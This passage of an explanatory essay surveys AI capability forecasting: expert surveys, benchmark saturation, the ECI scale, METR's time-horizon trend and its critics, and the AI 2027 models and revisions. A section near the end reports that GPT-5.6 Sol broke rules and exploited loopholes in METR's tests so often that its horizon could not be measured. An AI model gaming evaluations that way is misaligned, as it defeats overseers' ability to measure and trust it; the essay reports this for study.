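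Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median panellist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed it, and doing so could take years, so the question is formally still open.

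Small differences in wording can change what a forecast means. Murphy and colleagues first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked about panellists' views in 2030, so the answers meant that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". An expert could expect this and still think it very unlikely that most panellists would choose "rapid". The institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader noticed the problem.

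### When forecasters did well or expected too much

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts that 421 people gave in a survey around the start of 2025.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
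| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was being prepared or answered and pointed to faster progress. Many respondents who underestimated Cybench scores relied on a general sense that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had assumed slow algorithmic progress, came third.

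The same people expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd thinks company leaders have been slightly too optimistic about capabilities. He suggests that what they predict will happen within six months tends to take six to eighteen months.

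Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate on these benchmark questions than those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, if one of them thinks high scores don't bring it much closer. A better record of forecasting benchmark scores won't settle that disagreement. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil as an example of such a pair.

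### Why one test cannot be extrapolated far

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so even steady progress looks uneven. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems and the odds of solving a typical one rise fivefold each year. Over four years, its score goes from 2% to 9%, 34%, 72% and 93%. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would give a forecast of 24% for the third year instead of 72%, while extending the first year's growth rate would give almost 200%. Todd attributes some of his own low forecasts to this kind of straight-line extrapolation. Others made the opposite mistake on RE-Bench, where some forecasts exceeded the highest score that Epoch AI considers theoretically possible.

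By the fourth year, the score can rise by only 7 more points. Researchers call this benchmark saturation, which means that leading models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Recent tests have reached or approached saturation very quickly.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, main set | under 2%, at launch in 2024 | 94%, September 2026 |
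| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 (original 50 problems) | 97.6%, September 2026 (corrected set of 43) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 (standard harness) |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes Tier 4 as a set of exceptionally difficult problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch.

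Researchers can get some warning of higher scores by counting the problems that at least one model has solved. In October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath solved 29% of the problems, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found that 57% had been solved at least once. The 57% figure was a better guide to later scores, but no one could have predicted from it that the best score would pass 90% within a year.

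ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The score depends on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point difference between harnesses is larger than the gap between Astra's standard score and the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July. MATH scores also depend on the tools a model can use. Steinhardt's contest did not allow calculators, but soon after the 69.6% result of June 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool for running code.

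Researchers often find errors in a test only after models have become good at it. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, forecasters expected a score of 88%, but the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, so it doubted that they explained the shortfall. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, or higher if it had seen the expected answers in training, which OpenAI found had sometimes happened. The forecast may therefore have been too high because of faulty tests, rather than because forecasters overestimated the models' ability.

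### Joining many tests on one scale

To follow progress for longer than one test lasts, researchers can link an old test to a newer one through models that have taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. Its model is

score = *σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is a model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-curve from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the scores. It receives no dates and no information about compute, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

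On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. With these settings, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 a score of 93%. A model with a capability of 4.4 would score 99%. The difference in capability between that model and GPT-5 is much larger than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4, but the difference in their WinoGrande scores is smaller.

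The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line gives about 4.4 by October 2028. To make this easier to interpret, the paper converts capability to time horizon with a formula fitted to models that METR had measured:

time horizon = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The projected horizon is then 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, since the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which would be 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

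The top of the interval is about 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the growth rate alone is enough to produce that spread, because three years at 0.67 instead of 0.45 multiplies the horizon by about 11.4. So even this wide interval seems to leave little or no room for a trend break or an error in the conversion formula.

The data probably already contain one such break. The best-fitting single break is in April 2024, when growth rose 1.95-fold, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's results, probably because reasoning models arrived. But the evidence for a break was not strong at the time. When the researchers ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and the acceleration in the real data fell just short of their twofold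 threshold.

Later results have made the acceleration more convincing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to continuously updated data on a different scale. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too low because he placed them between the old and new trends.

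### What a point on the scale means

Nobody can say what a model with a score of 4.4, or of 180 on the ECI, could do. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would halving them all and doubling every slope. The researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did for temperature, and a model with a capability of 4 isn't twice as capable as one with 2.

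One suggestion is to measure progress against the gap between familiar models. The improvement projected for 2028 is roughly two jumps the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. People who used both models have some sense of how large one such jump is, but they can't tell from that which tasks will become possible after two more.

The straightness of the trend depends partly on the choice of *σ* as the curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others, and steady growth could then appear to speed up or slow down. The choice of benchmarks also matters. The set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

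A single number also hides differences between models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general ECI suggests. This may not matter much for an economy-wide forecast, but the general index would have been misleading for years in a forecast about automated programming.

### Expert judgement over decades

Forecasts of AGI differ far more than forecasts of test scores. The first row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

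| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The 421 forecasters, around the start of 2025 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |

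Murphy and colleagues add that the leaders of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Different definitions explain little of the gap between forecasts. The 421 forecasters gave the earliest date in the table even though their milestone was more demanding than the panel's, since "every task" seems to include physical work. The gap probably has more to do with who answered, because most of the 421 had heard of the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI risk.

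The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is closer to the late 2050s.

The record of such dates is poor. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. The panel's date of 2050 also falls in that range, 24 years after its survey. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like other people's, and writers still repeat this finding. AI Impacts later traced it to a misread spreadsheet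 column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so it is not evidence about whether expertise helps.

Better evidence on long-range judgement comes from outside AI. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for the border forecasts. These results are encouraging for some long-range forecasts, but Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that rarely change, and AI benchmark records change every few months.

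In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. Forecasters' accuracy so far is therefore little help in choosing between the early and late AGI dates. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

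## METR's time horizon: extrapolating the length of tasks

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, and points on the ECI are hard to interpret. METR tried to avoid both problems with the time horizon, which measures models in hours of skilled human work. Hours have no upper limit, and most people have some idea of the difference between an hour's work and a month's.

### Timing people, then testing models

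Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between about a second and about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a short program of typed commands). A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

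Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. They had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated how long those tasks would take. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and software scored every attempt.

A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

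*P*(success) = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls with length, and *σ* is the same S-curve that links capability to benchmark scores. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and fails 20% of the time on 24-minute tasks, which are a fifth as long. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model should succeed 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks, which are five times as long.

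The researchers use release dates only after calculating the horizons, when they plot the logarithm of each horizon against the date the model came out. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, which moves the line up without making it steeper. Slow human testers would have the same effect. If the testers all took ten times as long as they should have, each true horizon would be a tenth of the published one, and AI would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years.

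### The forecast for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful, so an AI that could work for a month might also be able to learn a job. Their central estimate for reaching this horizon was mid-2029. The 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to about mid-2030, which is very narrow for a forecast of this kind.

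The forecast's error range was narrow because it covered only some sources of error. The researchers resampled their tasks, models and runs, varied their statistical settings and added noise to the human times. None of this tests whether growth will continue at the same rate or success on these tasks will carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to those two questions and warn that "real forecasts will have larger error than this naive extrapolation". They expect the trend to speed up as AI is trained to work independently for longer, and eventually as AI does AI research. Slower growth in compute could slow the trend, and Whitfill and colleagues project delays of several years.

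METR also noticed signs that growth had already sped up. The horizon of o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), and the models of 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, there was about a 50% chance that AI would reach the one-month horizon in late 2026 or 2027. But METR had little confidence in this second forecast, because it relied on only seven frontier models.

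### Faster growth since 2024

The second forecast has been more accurate so far. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizons for several well-known models, and the last column of the table is derived from them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
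| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last row is much less certain than it looks, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time is about eight months if the true value is 5 hours, which would mean growth had slowed, and about six weeks if it is 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real.

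Noise in one model's measurement can't explain the whole record, though. Traced back from its central date of mid-2029, the original trend line passes through about 2.6 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is nearly twice that. Extrapolating from o3's 110 minutes instead gives about 5 hours for that month with a doubling time of 207 days, and nearly 8 hours with one of 143 days. In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported METR's result of roughly 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, again with a warning about noise.

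METR has changed its tests twice to keep up with improving models. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new version, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months across the old tasks and a new set. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the faster growth doesn't depend entirely on the original ones.

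A trend break in 2024 therefore fits the evidence better than one steady trend with scatter around it. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration and found one on three metrics, mostly covering programming and mathematics. It did not find one on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark.

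The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. If so, some of the speed-up may be a one-off. Developers began by using very little compute for reinforcement learning, so for a while they could increase it much faster than their total compute. The early move from a few GPUs to many gave training compute a similar boost. Forecasters can't determine from the time-horizon data when, or whether, the current boost will end.

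### The Wharton curves

A team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argued in February 2026 that the same data supported a plateau. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve and found that its midpoint, where growth is fastest, was far in the future. The Wharton team's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which implied that the fastest growth was already over. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

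The two teams measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Wharton's S-curve minimises squared error in the horizon itself, so a five-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, as for GPT-5. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons had risen in roughly a straight line on a linear scale. METR's horizon estimates are also least precise for those models, so the logarithmic fit seems the better choice.

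The Wharton team also proposed a reason growth might slow. They modeled the time horizon as a model's base ability multiplied by the boost it gets from reasoning, with each following its own S-curve. In their fit, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, just as reasoning models arrived and kept the horizon growing, and reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. After that, only a new breakthrough could sustain exponential growth, much as each faster type of aircraft engine extended the speed record.

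An S-curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling. The best models of June 2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the simple Wharton curve would level off at roughly four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the lower limit of its estimated horizon, 5 hours, is above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in its list of misidentified S-curves.

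That is a little unfair. The Wharton team said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast, called continued exponential growth plausible, and wanted mainly to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their two-part model also allows more growth than the simple curve. An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, so under this model the horizon could grow by a little more than a doubling after June 2026. At METR's latest growth rate, it would have reached that limit by early autumn. But METR could hardly detect a single missed doubling with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, so the two-part model looks unlikely rather than refuted.

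### From a week's work to a year's

The choice between the old and new rates matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. A forecaster could start from a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in late 2026. METR hasn't measured a horizon this long. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, and 40 hours is the top of that range.

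| Target horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.1 | 7.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | 20.3 months | 39.5 months |

Counting from November 2026, AI models reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 at the new rate and in early 2028 at the old one. Both dates fall before the original 80% interval begins, so if Todd's estimate is about right, that interval will probably prove too late. Most of the error will have come from the change in the growth rate between 2024 and 2026, which the researchers had noticed but couldn't yet confirm.

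The choice of rate moves the forecast date for a one-year horizon from summer 2028 to early 2030. Such a forecast would also be very hard to test, because timing a person on a year-long task takes a year, and at the new rate the horizon would grow tenfold in that time. METR would need to estimate the length of such tasks instead, so forecasters would be extending a trend in estimates.

### What the line measures

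Human timings are already scarce for the longer tasks. In the original study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of up to 30 seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at longer ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the newer version have no valid human timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate. Counting only successful attempts may also make hard tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional.

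In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the human testers were a small and biased sample of the researchers' peers, and that the tasks are too artificial to tell us much. Kwa and colleagues concede much of the second point. A computer scores every task, models don't have to work with anyone else, and few tasks involve scarce resources or severe penalties for mistakes.

METR used 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment, to test how much messiness affects performance. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. This is good evidence against the view that progress is confined to tidy problems. But a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks, so the result may not hold for work that only people can judge.

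The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent different gains in ability at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian modeled the relation between human time and difficulty for AI as a curve rather than a straight line, which improved predictions on held-out data. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

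This doesn't explain away the acceleration after 2024, which may have been larger when measured by difficulty than it looks on METR's graph. Most of the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 took place in the flat part of the scale, where a small improvement in ability produces a large increase in the horizon. The faster growth since then happened where each doubling takes a larger improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon itself has grown exponentially. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, a problem the ECI shares.

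Cheating causes even larger problems. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had evaluated, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The gap is about 4.6 doublings, or sixteen months of progress at the new rate. Excluding the attempts removed so many informative tasks that the estimate became useless. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

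Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done as instructed. Someone worried about what a model could do if it ignored the rules might instead count cheating as success, which gives a longer time horizon. A single point on a graph isn't enough to answer either person's question.

Even for models that follow the rules, a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but doubled at almost the same rate. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes, about a tenth of its record 50% horizon and no better than that of older models. Many employers would care most about a 95% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure one.

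The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, the critic of extinction probabilities, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

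These results come from one set of tests, and the models may improve quickly. But forecasters can't extrapolate a rate of improvement when no model has yet produced a useful design. Similarly, by August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were giving agents more work at several stages of AI research, but the agents still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

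### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at real assignments of different lengths. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the METR graph is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools.

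Naam compares these figures with estimates based on the ECI, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The estimates are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI, so they must be about six hours and nine hours respectively. He mostly leaves Anthropic out because it has published less, and because it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

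Much of the gap could arise because METR and the companies count different people's time. METR's testers are skilled but new to each task. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own engineers would need, correcting by a factor of 5 to 18 would reduce Naam's gaps to between about 2 and 8. Naam mentions such a correction, but puts it at up to ten and rightly says that it can't account for the whole gap.

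Impossible assignments also lower the 80% horizon considerably. Suppose that, before they are included, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's original study. If one assignment in ten is impossible whatever its length, the model must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% horizon by more than half. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, but he has to guess how common impossible assignments are.

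OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports more encouraging results. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

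Naam and OpenAI describe much the same data, and METR's logistic curve shows how both can be right. The curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month by treating the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
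| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Agents got much better at long tasks, but they still failed short tasks often enough that their success rate fell below 80% on anything longer than about 15 minutes. This calculation is rough because the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the two groups. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since he started from a lower figure and adjusted it upward.

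The success rates are also uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. An agent can also appear to finish a task but leave mistakes that a person has to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

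For a long-range forecast, the difference in growth rates matters far more than Naam's 33-fold gap in level, which models would close in about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. If the two rates in the table continued, OpenAI's agents would reach a 50% horizon of one working month in mid-2029, but an 80% horizon of one working day only in about 2034. Both dates are extrapolated from seven months of data from a single company. METR's first trend line was based on six years of data, and the trend still changed slope.

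## AI 2027 and its revisions: when AI speeds up its own development

METR's time-horizon trend was a main input to *AI 2027*, the best-known AI forecast of recent years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in March 2027 and the rest of AI research by August. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median at the time was 2028.

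Eli Lifland and colleagues published a timelines model alongside the scenario. In this model, as in Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, better AI speeds up AI research, so the growth rate depends on how advanced AI already is.

### A trend, a threshold and a feedback

The main version of the model starts from the time horizon at 80% reliability, which was about 15 minutes in March 2025. The horizon keeps doubling until it reaches the task length at which an AI could do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. Nobody knows what that length is, so the model draws it at random from a wide range and repeats the calculation thousands of times. In the model, AI also gradually speeds up research, so later progress takes less calendar time. A second version estimates when AI will match the best human scores on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research benchmark, then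 adds time for the ways real projects are harder.

Lifland and colleagues gave roughly equal chances to exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in the horizon, with a small chance of slower growth. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. An AI that could work on anything indefinitely would also have an infinite horizon, so the curve would have to become vertical at some point.

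If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a share *s* less time, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*) / *s*

This never exceeds *T*/*s*, however large *n* is. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *s* is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table also uses a first doubling of 4.5 months, starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, and leaves out the feedback from AI research.

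| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to a horizon of one working year | Months to 131 working years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 80 | 149 | never |
| Same length | 59 | 90 | never |
| 5% shorter | 44 | 58 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 34 | 40 | 45 |
| 15% shorter | 26 | 29 | 30 |

Counting from March 2025, AI would reach a one-year time horizon around the end of 2027 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, in early 2030 if every doubling took the same time, and in late 2031 if each took 5% longer. The choice of threshold matters much less if doublings get shorter. If each is 10% shorter, raising the threshold from one working year to 131 delays the date by only six months.

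These cases are hard to tell apart using early data. After three doublings, the doubling time has fallen from 4.5 months to 3.9 if *s* is 5%, or to 3.3 if *s* is 10%. METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, spanned nearly four doublings.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. METR had measured only about a dozen models, and titotal showed that several different curves fitted those measurements but gave very different dates for a superhuman coder. Lifland and colleagues had chosen a faster-than-exponential curve in advance, on conceptual grounds. Titotal found those grounds weak and showed that the curve matched the earlier data poorly. The simulations also left out most of the uncertainty about the curve's shape, so their range of dates made the forecast look better supported than it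 was.

Titotal also objects that, under the formula above, the starting horizon hardly affects the forecast date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If AI could manage only tasks of about a millisecond in March 2025, a million times shorter than the real figure, the curve would still reach a one-year horizon after 44 months instead of 34. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

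Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that the model contained mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but he didn't accept that the mistakes changed the conclusion. He still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He also said there were good reasons to use a faster-than-exponential curve, even if the data couldn't confirm it, and challenged critics to build a better model. titotal replied that a rough model is harmless until people treat it as rigorous when making important decisions.

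The data available in 2025 could not support a median accurate to within a year or two, so titotal was right that the model could not estimate the date precisely. But those data did not rule out 2027 either, which was all that Lifland's more modest claim required.

### Eleven months of revisions

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which estimates how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need, then simulates how quickly research supplies it. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Automating coding lets researchers run more experiments, though chips still limit how many. Later in the simulation, AI also acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

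The new model's dates for full coding automation were about three years later than the old one's. The group attributed most of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The size of that speedup surprised them less than a year later.

The dates then moved earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), which cited newly tested models and METR's revised test. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. About eleven doublings separate a one-hour horizon from one working year, so on an exponential trend this change alone would make the date more than 16 months earlier. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about another six months.

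By August the group was looking for alternatives to the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreement about the curve's shape could produce vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one using AI companies' revenue and one using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

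The simple form of the uplift method uses three estimates from Kokotajlo: AI made programmers twice as fast, the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Raising the target uplift to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months, so titotal's complaint about an assumed shape is weaker here than it was in 2025.

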